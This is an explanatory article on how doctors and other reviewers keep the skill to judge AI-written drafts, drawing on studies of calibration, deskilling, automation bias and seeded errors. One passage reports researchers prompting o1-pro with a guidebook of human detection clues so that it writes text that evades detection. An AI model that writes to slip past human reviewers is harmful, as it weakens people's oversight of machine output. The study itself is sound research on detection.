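# How professionals keep the ability to judge AI-written drafts

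## What it means to be calibrated to a draft

In many professions, language models now write first drafts of work such as letters about patients, legal briefs, client memos and computer programs. A qualified person then reads, corrects and signs the draft. She used to produce the work and now mostly judges it, so its quality depends on how good her judgement is and on whether she knows how good it is. Researchers have studied that judgement in medicine, law, software and accounting, and for much longer in aviation and security screening, where people supervised machines decades before language models. Some of the older evidence concerns tools that detect things such as shadows on X-rays, and applies to drafting only by analogy.

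Suppose a hospital doctor is sending a patient home. The hospital's software has generated a discharge summary from the chart, and the family doctor will use this summary to learn what happened on the ward and which medicines to continue. The summary is fluent and almost all of it is right, but it lists a blood thinner that the ward stopped on Tuesday. The hospital doctor has the chart open in the next window and a few minutes to approve the summary or flag it for correction.

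A draft is flawed if it contains an error that matters, as this one does. A missing comma would not count. The error rate of drafts is the share that are flawed before anyone reviews them. The doctor's catch rate is the share of flawed drafts that she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound drafts that she wrongly flags. Neither rate means much without the other, since a doctor who flagged four drafts in five at random would have a catch rate of about 80% but also a false-alarm rate of about 80%.

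Calibration is the match between how confident a doctor is that a draft is sound and how often drafts she is that confident about turn out to be sound. If she feels 99% sure about each of a hundred letters and 99 of them are fine, she is calibrated. Discrimination is the ability to tell flawed drafts from sound ones. A doctor can easily have one without the other. Suppose one letter in twenty is flawed. A doctor who opens none of them and declares each one 95% likely to be sound is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Her colleague might have the opposite problem. He picks out every flawed letter but feels only 60% sure of the ones he passes, so he keeps phoning the ward to confirm details that are right.

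None of this depends on who wrote the letter, since a tired colleague could have typed the same wrong medicine. Genuine work meets the field's standard and is what it claims to be. A summary that describes an examination nobody carried out is not what it claims to be, however well it reads. Provenance, meaning who or what produced the text, is a separate matter. Someone who can see that a machine wrote the letter still does not know whether the patient should take the blood thinner.

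The doctor also has two skills that are easy to confuse. Her productive skill is writing the summary herself from the chart, and her evaluative skill is judging a summary that came from elsewhere. Crowston and Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, break work with an AI system into steps: the person assesses the task, perhaps writes a prompt, assesses the result, accepts, edits or regenerates it, and finishes. The person assesses twice but no longer writes the draft. They say domain knowledge makes good assessment possible. One study they review, by Wang, Gao and Agarwal, followed 80 people who assigned billing codes to medical records with the help of AI suggestions. The more experienced coders gained more from the tool because they could see faster whether a suggested code fitted. This is consistent with evaluative skill growing out of productive skill, but experienced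 coders have presumably also done plenty of checking, so the result doesn't show which kind of experience helped.

### One thousand drafts

Suppose the doctor now reviews 1,000 letters, of which 50 are flawed. She catches 80% of the flawed ones, which is 40, and misses 10. She wrongly flags 10% of the 950 sound ones, which is 95. She passes the other 865 letters, of which 10, or 1.2%, are flawed. If her catch rate falls to 40% over the next two years and nothing else changes, she catches 20 flawed letters and misses 30. She then passes 885 letters, of which 3.4% are flawed.

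In general, if *e* is the error rate of drafts, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{flawed share of passed drafts} = \frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

The number of flaws the doctor lets through depends on 1 − *c*, the share she misses. When her catch rate drops from 80% to 40%, she catches half as many flaws and lets through three times as many. Her approval used to be wrong about once in 87 letters and is now wrong about once in 30. Unless her confidence falls to match, she is overconfident and no longer calibrated.

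She has no good way to notice this from her daily work. She gets some feedback on the letters she flags, because somebody checks the chart and finds out whether she was right. But the letters she passes are sent out, and if one does harm, it happens weeks later in somebody else's practice, and she may never hear about it.

The doctor's correct flags have fallen from 40 out of 135 to 20 out of 115, but she could hardly tell from this change that her judgment has declined. If she were as sharp as ever and the vendor had improved the software so that only 25 letters in 1,000 were flawed, she would have 20 correct flags out of about 118, which is almost the same result.

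| | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 40% | Catch rate 80%, better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts in 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Drafts she flags | 135 | 115 | about 118 |
| Flags that prove right | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Drafts she passes | 865 | 885 | about 882 |
| Flawed drafts she passes | 10 (1.2%) | 30 (3.4%) | 5 (0.6%) |

To measure her catch rate, somebody has to know which letters are flawed without relying on her judgment. Rechecking a sample of the letters she passed works poorly when flaws are rare. Even a perfect auditor who reread 50 of them would find nothing wrong more than half the time in her good period and about one time in six in her bad one. It is more efficient to use seeded errors, which are known flaws that someone places in the work stream to measure whether reviewers catch them. Out of 50 seeded errors, she would flag about 40 in the good period and about 20 in the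 bad. The hospital could also test or train her away from live work on a case library, a collection of examples whose correct assessment is already known.

### How a catch rate comes to be 40%

Deskilling is the loss of a skill. The doctor has been deskilled if two years of reading drafts have left her unable to spot errors that she used to spot. Her junior colleague, who arrived after the software did and has never written a summary from a bare chart, also catches 40%. His case is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence that one could have seen, and it can affect people who have the necessary skill. The doctor shows it when she knows how to check a medicine list and has the chart in the next window, but signs the draft without checking.

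An experiment by Dell'Acqua, which Crowston and Bolici describe, suggests how strong this last effect can be among capable people. Recruiters evaluated job applications with AI support of varying quality. Expert recruiters with the less accurate system were more likely to read the applications carefully themselves, and they judged them more accurately than those with the better system. With the better system, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones. It is more likely that they had stopped reading the applications carefully than that they had lost their skill during the experiment.

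Separating these cases requires measuring unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does the task with the tool switched off. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposal for testing people who check claims with AI, Trattner (2026) explains that such measurements are easy to misread. Suppose the doctor scores 90 with the tool and 80 without it on the same afternoon. The ten-point difference is what the tool contributes that day and isn't evidence of lost skill, since she may well have scored 80 before the hospital bought it. Comparisons between groups can also mislead. If people who practised with AI later score below people who practised without it, they have learned less than they would have without AI, but both groups may have improved. Showing deskilling requires comparable measurements of people before and after they start using the tool, and some reason to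 think that nothing else changed in between.

"Deskilling" also has an older sense, which causes confusion. Crowston and Bolici use it mainly to describe jobs in which the work left for humans requires less skill than the original job did. They cite an experiment by Campero and colleagues in which 50 people who were not programmers built a web page with a language model, and 95% of them finished in about the same time as professionals with the same help. That may be bad for programmers' wages, but it didn't make any programmer worse at programming.

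### Bainbridge's irony

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argues that automating an industrial process takes away the practice its operators need to deal with failures. Engineers automate the routine work and keep a human operator to handle the exceptions, including the machine's failures. Recognising and dealing with a failure takes skill, which people maintain by doing routine work. Without that practice, the operator is least prepared when a failure comes.

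This problem gets worse as the machine improves, because failures become rarer, and rare errors are also harder to stay alert for. Engineers who supervise coding tools now describe the same problem. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to AI-assisted office work and extends it to people who check drafts selectively. Because most documents are not high-stakes, workers who scrutinize only the high-stakes ones get little regular practice and are rusty when an important draft arrives.

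When applied to drafts, the argument is weakest in its claim that routine *production* maintains the skill. An operator in a control room may have little to do until an alarm sounds, whereas the doctor reads letters all day and compares them with charts, which may itself be practice in evaluation. The argument holds if evaluative skill depends on having recently written summaries oneself, but it loses much of its force if reviewing alone can maintain that skill. The thousand-draft example gives some reason for pessimism, since the doctor hears about her false alarms but seldom about her misses. The junior doctor also never had the skill, whereas the operator in Bainbridge's argument once did.

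The argument also does not establish how fast skill declines, and researchers do not always find a decline. Trattner cites work by Karny and colleagues on a dynamic decision-making task. AI assistance improved performance while it was available, but the researchers detected neither a later drop in skill nor any learning that carried over. One null result on one task does not refute Bainbridge, but it means her conclusion needs to be tested in each trade.

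### What people report, and how they grade themselves

Some of the evidence on whether people check AI output less is self-reported. Lee and colleagues (seven authors, six of them at Microsoft Research) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 usable, real examples of that use. For each example, they said whether they had done any critical thinking, which most of them understood as ensuring the quality of the work. They also rated, on five-point scales, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output.

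Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 examples, or 59%. Each additional point of confidence in the AI went with roughly half the odds of critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.69 in log odds). Each additional point of confidence in doing the task unaided went with odds about 30% higher, and each additional point of confidence in evaluating the output went with odds about 36% higher, but the statistical evidence for these two figures is much weaker. Participants also compared the effort that various kinds of thinking took with and without AI. They reported that evaluation took less effort with AI in 55% of the relevant examples and more in about 16%.

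The participants' explanations are in some ways more useful than the coefficients, because they distinguish people unwilling to check the output from those unable to. A sales representative had a daily quota to meet and no time to check the result. Someone who wrote marketing pages left the checking to others on the team. But 58 participants described obstacles to inspecting the output, such as not knowing the subject well enough to tell whether the answer was right, and more time would not have helped them.

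All of these findings are self-reported, and Lee and colleagues make no causal claim. They noticed that participants sometimes confused less effort in general with less critical thinking, particularly when they were happy with the AI's output. Their sample also leaned towards younger and more technically skilled people. More importantly, nobody assessed the drafts, so the survey provides no catch rate or false-alarm rate and can't show whether the people who trusted the AI were wrong to. Someone who uses AI to fix grammar, and correctly believes that it rarely makes mistakes, loses little by not checking. The survey also doesn't show that anyone's skill has declined, since, as Trattner points out, people who report putting in less effort are describing an experience.

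To compare people's confidence with the truth, researchers need tasks with known answers. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) used 20 logical-reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, the American law school entrance exam. In the first study, 246 people solved the problems with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, a 2024 model) in a panel beside the question, and they had to consult it at least once per problem. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. The final estimate is a rough test of calibration, and the individual ratings allow a test of discrimination.

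On average, participants got 13.0 answers right and thought they had got 16.5. Their confidence averaged 82.5 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones, a small difference. The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person's confidence is higher on a randomly chosen right answer than on a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.62, and 36 of the 246 participants did no better than guessing. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, slightly more than the people using it, who seem to have introduced at least as many errors as they corrected. By their own accounts, 145 participants relied heavily on the AI, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer.

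In the preprint's second study, people overestimated their scores by just under four problems whether or not they used AI. This does not support the title of Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The first study had taken its no-AI comparison from an older dataset, but for the second the researchers recruited a no-AI group and promised participants in both groups a bonus for accurate self-assessment. The 245 people with AI got 13.3 problems right and estimated 17.1, while the 207 without it got 9.7 right and estimated 13.6. The groups' AUCs were 0.62 and 0.61, respectively. AI raised scores by more than three and a half problems, but people's knowledge of their own performance was about as poor with it as without it.

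Even that comparison has weaknesses. Fernandes and colleagues do not state that they assigned people to the two groups at random. They also started with 250 people in each group and excluded 43 from the no-AI group but only 5 from the AI group, mostly for finishing too quickly, so the groups may have differed in more than their use of AI. But a later experiment with 704 participants, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), found a similar result for the effect of AI. Participants predicted their scores on a final test out of six, and their errors did not differ significantly between the group without AI and the four groups with it. In that experiment, people underestimated their scores by between half a point and one point on average. People therefore overestimate themselves on some tasks and when asked in some ways, and it would be a mistake to apply the figure of four problems in twenty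 to a hospital or a law firm.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the law-school results to the doctor. Each puzzle had five options and one right answer, and solving it took no legal knowledge. Few of the people solving the puzzles had ever taken the test, and they graded their own answers after less than an hour with the tool. The doctor, by contrast, grades a document in a field she has spent years learning.

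In both studies, participants who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more, though the correlation was weak, at about 0.2 each time. In the second study, they were also slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The correlation between self-rated technical understanding and AUC, which measures this ability, was −0.21.

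## How people learn to recognise real work: athletes, physicists and frequent ChatGPT users

A hospital doctor who has handled discharge summaries for years may sense that one is wrong before she can say why. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when professionals should trust such impressions. They expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often saw a workable plan at once and never compared it with others. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training as a young man in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could predict how each would turn out, even after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

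They eventually agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This works only if the situation contains cues that reliably go with the outcome, and the person has had long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests turned positive, because the infection has early signs and they had seen enough sick babies to learn them. People who predict share prices also get plenty of practice, but they have no reliable cues to learn, because the price already reflects whatever the public knows.

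The doctor has reliable cues to a flawed summary, since the chart shows when the ward stopped a medicine, but feedback is less reliable. A pharmacist may ring within the hour about an impossible dose, so the doctor soon learns to notice such doses, but nobody rings about a diagnosis the summary left out. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise, and they think most professionals have it. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable and much worse at reading signs of fraud.

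Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his hunches come true. A reviewer could make a milder version of this mistake by rewriting correct sentences in a letter. When the letter causes no trouble, she takes this as evidence that she caught an error.

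She can't rely on her confidence to decide which impressions to trust. Kahneman and Klein argue that people cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill, and that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is. They were writing long before language models, but a fluent draft must be close to the worst case, because its sentences fit together whether or not they are true.

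Writing summaries didn't give doctors the feedback that reviewing lacks, either. When a doctor left a diagnosis out of a summary she wrote herself, the family doctor was no quicker to complain. If writing summaries made her a better judge of them, it must have done so in some other way.

### Learning a standard by judging work

A doctor can check the chart to see whether the ward stopped the blood thinner, but not whether the summary puts the most important thing first. Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, calls criteria like the second one fuzzy. His example is originality, because an essay can fall anywhere between wholly original and wholly unoriginal. A verdict on such criteria often can't be confirmed independently, only checked against another competent person's judgement. This makes the feedback Kahneman and Klein want harder to supply,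 because it has to come from someone who already understands the standard.

Sadler, an education researcher at the University of Queensland, asked why students often get regular, accurate judgements of their work and still don't improve. He thinks it is because a grade leaves out most of what a student needs. She has to hold roughly the same concept of quality as her teacher, compare her work with it as she produces it, and know some ways to close the gap. In his view, students can develop these abilities by evaluating work themselves, and a course that gives them no chance to do so limits how good they can get.

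Suppose someone at the hospital tells the doctor that she caught 31 of 50 seeded errors. In Sadler's terms, that is a grade. To improve, she would need to go through the 19 she missed with a colleague who can explain why each one matters. The junior doctor might also learn the standard by judging summaries alongside a senior doctor and arguing about the verdicts.

Sadler offers a theory, without an experiment, about whether people must be able to do a task to judge it. He quotes the eighteenth-century poet William Shenstone with approval: "Every good poet includes a critick; the reverse will not hold". On this view, anyone who can write a good summary can judge one, and some people can judge summaries without being able to write them. Sadler doesn't take a side on whether people who write are better judges than people who only read. Researchers have most directly tested whether people who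 do a task judge it better than people who only watch in basketball.

### Players, watchers and novices

In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008) showed 30 men short films of free throws and asked them to predict whether the ball would go in. Ten were players from the Italian professional league. Ten were expert watchers, five coaches and five sports journalists, who watched basketball for about eight hours a week and had an average of 17 years' experience of the game. The other ten were students who had never played. The researchers filmed 12 throws, half successful, and cut each film off at ten different points, making 120 clips. In the shortest clips the player had barely begun to move, and in the longest the ball was almost at the basket. After each clip, the viewer pressed a key for "in", "out" or "I don't know".

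| | Players | Expert watchers | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 66.7% | 43.8% | 40.4% |
| Wrong | 3.8% | 16.9% | 10.2% |
| "I don't know" | 29.5% | 39.3% | 49.4% |
| Right, out of the clips they called | 95% | 72% | 80% |

The players were far better than the watchers, and the watchers were not detectably better than the students. The gap was widest while the ball was still in the shooter's hands, so the players were probably reading his body, while the other two groups mostly had to wait for the ball's flight. The last row of the table, calculated from the others, is more worrying for anyone who reviews for a living. The watchers answered more often than the students did, and a larger share of their answers were wrong. With ten people in each group, the difference in wrong answers between watchers and students just missed statistical significance. Still, years of watching seem to have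 made these men more willing to answer but no more accurate.

In a second experiment, the researchers applied magnetic pulses over the part of the brain that controls movement and measured how strongly a muscle in the viewer's hand responded. Both players and watchers responded more to basketball than to soccer. But only the players' hand muscle responded more strongly to misses than to successful throws, and only in clips that ended as the ball left the shooter's hand. At that instant, the angle of the shooter's little finger was the only joint measurement that differed between misses and successful throws. The players seem to have used their own experience of shooting to pick up an error that the watchers' brains did not register.

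This is the best evidence for the view that one must do the work to judge it, and one detail is uncomfortably close to the doctor's situation. The coaches among the watchers had stopped playing about nine years earlier on average. Aglioti and colleagues report coaches and journalists together, so their results don't show whether the coaches did better than the journalists. But these former players made up half of a group that scored about the same as beginners.

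This result may not apply directly to documents. Nobody assigned these men to play or to watch, and perhaps boys who can read a shooter's hand are the ones who become professionals. A free throw is a bodily movement that lasts less than a second, and motor skill is unlikely to help a reader much with a medicine list. The watchers' scores are also hard to explain on Kahneman and Klein's account. A free throw contains valid cues, as the players' scores show, and anyone watching finds out within a second whether it went in. Yet the watchers apparently learned little from 17 years of this. Perhaps they seldom had to predict anything. A player who misjudges a shot ends up in the wrong place for the rebound, but a journalist can wait to see whether it goes in. If that is right, the doctor who skims a draft and then signs it is like the watchers. She would be closer to the players if she decided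 which medicines should be on the list before looking at the draft, even if she never typed a word of the summary.

### A sociologist among physicists, and the chick sexers

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, without ever doing their work himself. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), he and his colleague Robert Evans argue that spending a long time talking with specialists can make a person fluent in the language of their field, even if that person can't practise it. They call this fluency interactional expertise, and the ability to practise contributory expertise.

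To test himself, Collins answered seven questions about gravitational-wave physics that called for explanation rather than calculation. One physicist in the field wrote the questions, and another also answered them. Nine researchers in the field then read both sets of answers and tried to say which came from the physicist. Seven could not tell, and the other two wrongly picked Collins.

If judging work required doing it, Collins should have found this very difficult. To write answers that physicists accepted, he had to tell good answers from bad ones, at least for those questions. But he was one man answering seven questions, and they tested whether he could talk like a physicist, not whether he could find mistakes in a physicist's paper. His fluency also took decades of conversation with people who did the work themselves. A doctor who stops drafting could perhaps keep her judgement by talking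 with colleagues who still draft, but it is less clear how she would keep it if the whole ward had stopped.

Sorting newly hatched chicks by sex is a purer case of judging without doing, because the sorters cannot practise producing what they judge. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, report that experts can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second. People had long assumed that this took years of practice. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that experts claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide and simply see that a chick is male or female.

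Biederman and Shiffrar showed 18 photographs of the relevant part of the chick to people who had never done the job. After brief instruction on which structure to look at and how its shape differs between the sexes, the novices improved. So part of a skill that experts could not put into words depended on a feature that someone could point out in a few minutes. The neonatal nurses also could not describe at first how they recognised an infection. Researchers went through particular cases with them in detail and drew up a list of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Kahneman and Klein recount that one of those researchers and a new colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a course for new nurses.

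This is the most hopeful of the results for a reviewer who no longer drafts. If the software typically carries forward medicines that the ward has stopped, somebody can tell every doctor to compare the list with the last three days of the chart, and a junior can do that as well as a senior. But getting better at judging 18 photographs is much less demanding than sorting a thousand live birds an hour. Somebody also has to discover the telling feature first, and it has to stay the same, even though a vendor's software, unlike a chick's anatomy, may change.

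People can therefore learn to judge work without doing it. They become good judges when there are cues to find and they have practised judging and learned whether they were right, or when someone has shown them the cue. Doing the work is one way to get that practice, and the basketball findings suggest that it can reveal cues that are nearly invisible to outsiders. In a discharge summary, those cues are most likely to be omissions. A doctor who writes the summary from the chart comes across the diagnosis that belongs in it, while one who starts from a draft sees only what the draft includes. But this is conjecture, because none of these researchers had people stop doing the work and then measured their judgement again. A doctor who stops writing summaries also still examines patients and prescribes for them, and that practice, more than the writing, may be how she knows that a blood thinner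 matters. A programmer who stops writing code gives up a much larger part of the job.

### Five people who could spot AI articles

Some people have recently learned to recognise AI-written text without being taught. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, tested how well people can tell AI-written articles from human ones. They hired nine native English speakers through the freelancing website Upwork, and each read 60 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Thirty came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. GPT-4o wrote the other 30 from the same titles and subtitles, so that the topics wouldn't reveal which articles were AI-written. For each article, the readers said whether a person or an AI had written it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages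 that gave them clues, and explained their decision in a paragraph.

Five of the nine often used language models for writing tasks such as editing and copywriting. On average they correctly identified 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly labelled 3.3% of the human ones as AI (the false-positive rate). The other four never used language models or used them only for things other than writing. They labelled 56.7% of the AI articles and 52.5% of the human ones as AI, which is close to chance. A table in the paper gives slightly different false-positive rates, 4.0% and 51.7%, but the five frequent users' individual results average 3.3%.

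Since half the articles were written by humans, the frequent users were right about 95% of the time and the others about 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Yet the others were nearly as confident, averaging 4.03 out of 5 compared with 4.39 for the frequent users, as Kahneman and Klein would expect.

The inexperienced readers took any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI. They also expected AI to make more grammatical mistakes than human writers, when it makes fewer, and assumed that anything in a neutral tone was written by AI. The frequent users knew which words the models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament". Across all the experiments, 53% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary and 36% mentioned sentence structure, such as a habit of listing things in threes. About a quarter mentioned grammar, often because it was too perfect, and a similar share mentioned a lack of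 originality. The frequent users also noticed when everyone quoted in an article sounded like its author. One noticed that the models kept giving invented people the same names, and 63% of the GPT-4o articles did contain an Emily or a Sarah.

The frequent ChatGPT users most likely learned to recognise AI-written text through their ordinary work, since Russell and colleagues gave them no training and never told them which articles they had got wrong. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a draft every day knows that a machine wrote each one. She has seen hundreds of correctly labelled examples, and the models' habits were regular enough to learn. Her job therefore meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning to tell whether a machine wrote a text. She learns much less about whether the drafts are *right*, because they aren't labelled as right or wrong when they appear.

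Five people is a very small sample. The researchers began with five readers of varied backgrounds. Four did badly, and one, who edited AI text every day, did almost perfectly. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds like hers, and all four did well on the same articles. These four are better evidence than she is, because the researchers chose them before knowing their scores. But people who edit and write copy are presumably also attentive readers, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the group's success came from familiarity with ChatGPT. Testing professional editors who had never used a language model would have helped separate the two.

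### When the model changes

The same five people then judged four more sets of articles, each with 30 written by AI and 30 by humans. In one set, the AI articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from another company. In another, the researchers paraphrased GPT-4o's articles to disguise them. The last two sets used o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released while the research was under way. For the final set, the researchers turned the five readers' lists of clues into a guidebook and instructed o1-pro to write articles that would get past someone using it. The table shows how many AI articles each person identified in each set, with the number of human articles they wrongly called AI in brackets.

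| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, evading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 29 (1) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 29 (2) | 27 (7) |
| Reader 2 | 29 (0) | 24 (9) | 26 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) |
| Reader 3 | 26 (2) | 30 (0) | 28 (0) | 5 (0) | 0 (1) |
| Reader 4 | 27 (2) | 29 (4) | 30 (3) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) |
| Reader 5 | 28 (0) | 28 (2) | 28 (0) | 28 (0) | 28 (0) |
| Majority of the five | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 29 (0) | 30 (0) |

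The majority vote misclassified one article in 300. Of the automatic detectors Russell and colleagues tried, only the commercial product Pangram did about as well. Four of the five readers remained accurate on o1-pro's articles, and they seem to have known the task was harder. The group's average confidence fell from 4.39 on the first set to 4.21 on o1-pro's ordinary articles, and on the evasive ones they gave about 15% of their decisions the lowest possible confidence rating.

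Reader 3 recognised every Claude article, then one in six of o1-pro's, then none of the evasive ones. This seems to be because Reader 3 relied on a single cue, taking informality as a sign of a human writer, and o1-pro used contractions and slang more freely. Two-thirds of Reader 3's explanations for o1-pro articles mentioned formality, but none of those for the two earlier sets did. Reader 2 had a smaller setback of the same kind. This reader, who had never used Claude and relied more than the others on spotting overused words, missed a fifth of Claude's articles and judged 30% of the human ones to be AI-written. Three other readers who didn't know Claude had no such trouble, perhaps because they looked for features that the two companies' models shared.

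So the skill can carry over to a new model, but that depends on which cues a person has learned, and people who lose it may not notice. The panel's vote hides this loss, because the score stays at 100% when four good readers outvote Reader 3. A hospital discharge summary gets only one reviewer, and if that person judges like Reader 3, nobody is there to outvote them.

o1-pro dates from late 2024, and developers have brought out several generations of models since. The results of Russell and colleagues therefore cannot vouch for anyone's ability to recognise a draft written in 2026. They do show how quickly that ability could go out of date. Chicks do not change shape when somebody publishes a guide to sexing them, but the researchers needed only a prompt to turn the readers' clues into instructions for avoiding detection. Many clues survived. The evasive articles gave people titles such as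 "Dr." far more often than human journalists do, for example. The guidebook was also a poor substitute for the people who had supplied it. When the researchers gave it to GPT-4o and asked the model to reason step by step and act as the detector, it identified 78% of AI articles overall but only 3.3% of the evasive ones. They did not try teaching it to the four inexperienced readers, which would have been the closest parallel to the chick-sexing experiment.

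### Who wrote it, and whether it is right

If recognising AI writing depends on familiarity with it, years of professional training should not be enough. Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, tested this on 49 primary care clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania. About a third were physicians and the rest were advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. Three-quarters had no experience of AI tools in medical practice. Each read 20 patient messages with replies, ten written by doctors and ten by GPT-3.5, which was already an older model at the time.

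The clinicians correctly identified 73% of the GPT replies but attributed half of the doctors' replies to AI, so they were right about 61 or 62% of the time overall. Part of the 73% therefore reflects a readiness to suspect AI. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses to patient messages* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 392 members of the public classified AI and human replies each correctly about 65% of the time. The messages were different, so the two figures don't show that laypeople are better at this than clinicians, but they also give no sign that a medical career helps.

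The comparison with Russell and colleagues' study is also inexact, because a full-length article contains many more clues than a short reply. Kaur and colleagues had also prompted GPT-3.5 to be brief and to sound like a doctor's office. Reader 4 would quite possibly have struggled with those replies too.

Kaur and colleagues also asked the clinicians to rate the replies on a scale from 0 to 5. The GPT replies averaged 4.05 for medical accuracy and the doctors' replies 3.95, a difference that could easily be chance. The GPT replies scored higher for empathy, at 3.57 against 3.07. The clinicians who were good at spotting GPT did not rate quality significantly differently from the rest, though with only 49 people, a modest difference could have gone undetected. Because nobody had established which replies were medically correct, the ratings are only opinions and can't show whether the clinicians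 overlooked errors of substance, as clinicians reviewing AI drafts sometimes do.

Russell and colleagues did not examine factual accuracy either, explaining that it did not seem to be an important clue for their readers, who were judging articles on a wide range of subjects. So a reader can be nearly perfect at recognising AI text without checking its facts.

Some documents, such as a student's essay, are genuine only if the named author wrote them. This doesn't apply to the discharge summary, since everyone in the hospital knows that the software drafted it. Suppose the doctor could recognise AI text as well as the frequent users and flagged every letter that she thought was machine-written. Out of 1,000 letters, all drafted by the software and 50 of them flawed, she would flag about 927, including 46 flawed letters and 881 sound ones. Her catch rate and her false-alarm rate would both be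 about 93%, so she would separate flawed letters from sound ones no better than if she had picked the 927 at random.

The vendor could also make the software's prose less recognisable without correcting any of its mistakes, much as the researchers did with o1-pro. Within a single letter, the mistaken line about the blood thinner reads just like the correct lines around it.

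## Physicians checking AI drafts and AI readings: how far expertise protects

The hospital doctor has the medical knowledge and the patient's chart she needs to see that the blood thinner doesn't belong in the summary. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians apply their knowledge when they are given a draft. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician received 18 messages like those patients send their doctors through a portal website or app. Every message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it in the simulation. Four of the drafts contained a deliberately planted error, and the other 14 were sound.

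### Four seeded errors

Physicians needed both close reading and current knowledge to catch the errors that Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, which a physician could miss by recognising the name's general shape instead of reading it closely. Another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination that would have looked fine to anyone who didn't know the guidance had changed.

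The remaining two drafts were replies to patients who needed urgent care. One patient had signs of a possible blood clot, and the draft did not reflect their urgency. The other was a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood, and the draft contained general advice about stomach viruses. To catch these errors, the physician had to read the patient's message almost as if there were no draft, work out what might be wrong, and notice that the reply didn't mention it.

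In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, the average physician caught about 33% of the flawed drafts, which is lower than the 40% to which the doctor in the thousand-draft example declined. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, 15 missed the ketoacidosis, and only one caught all four errors.

Seven to nine physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four others must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that used edits as a measure of careful review would have counted these physicians as careful.

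Afterwards, 19 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 18 that they were trustworthy and 15 that they were safe to use. Some of this is probably overconfidence, but these answers don't show how well calibrated each physician was, because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound and a physician can think the drafts are safe in general while doubting a particular one.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine, which is Bainbridge's problem occurring within a single sitting. They also mention automation bias, tiredness, and the difficulty of thinking of another diagnosis after reading a plausible one in the draft. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

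The experiment also can't show how many of the misses the drafts caused. Neither account of it mentions a group of physicians who answered the same messages without drafts, and some physicians would presumably have given the old vaccine advice unprompted. The draft did little harm if 12 out of 20 would have done so, but a great deal if only one would have. The accounts don't give a false-alarm rate either, so the one physician who caught everything might have been a sharp reader or simply rewritten every draft.

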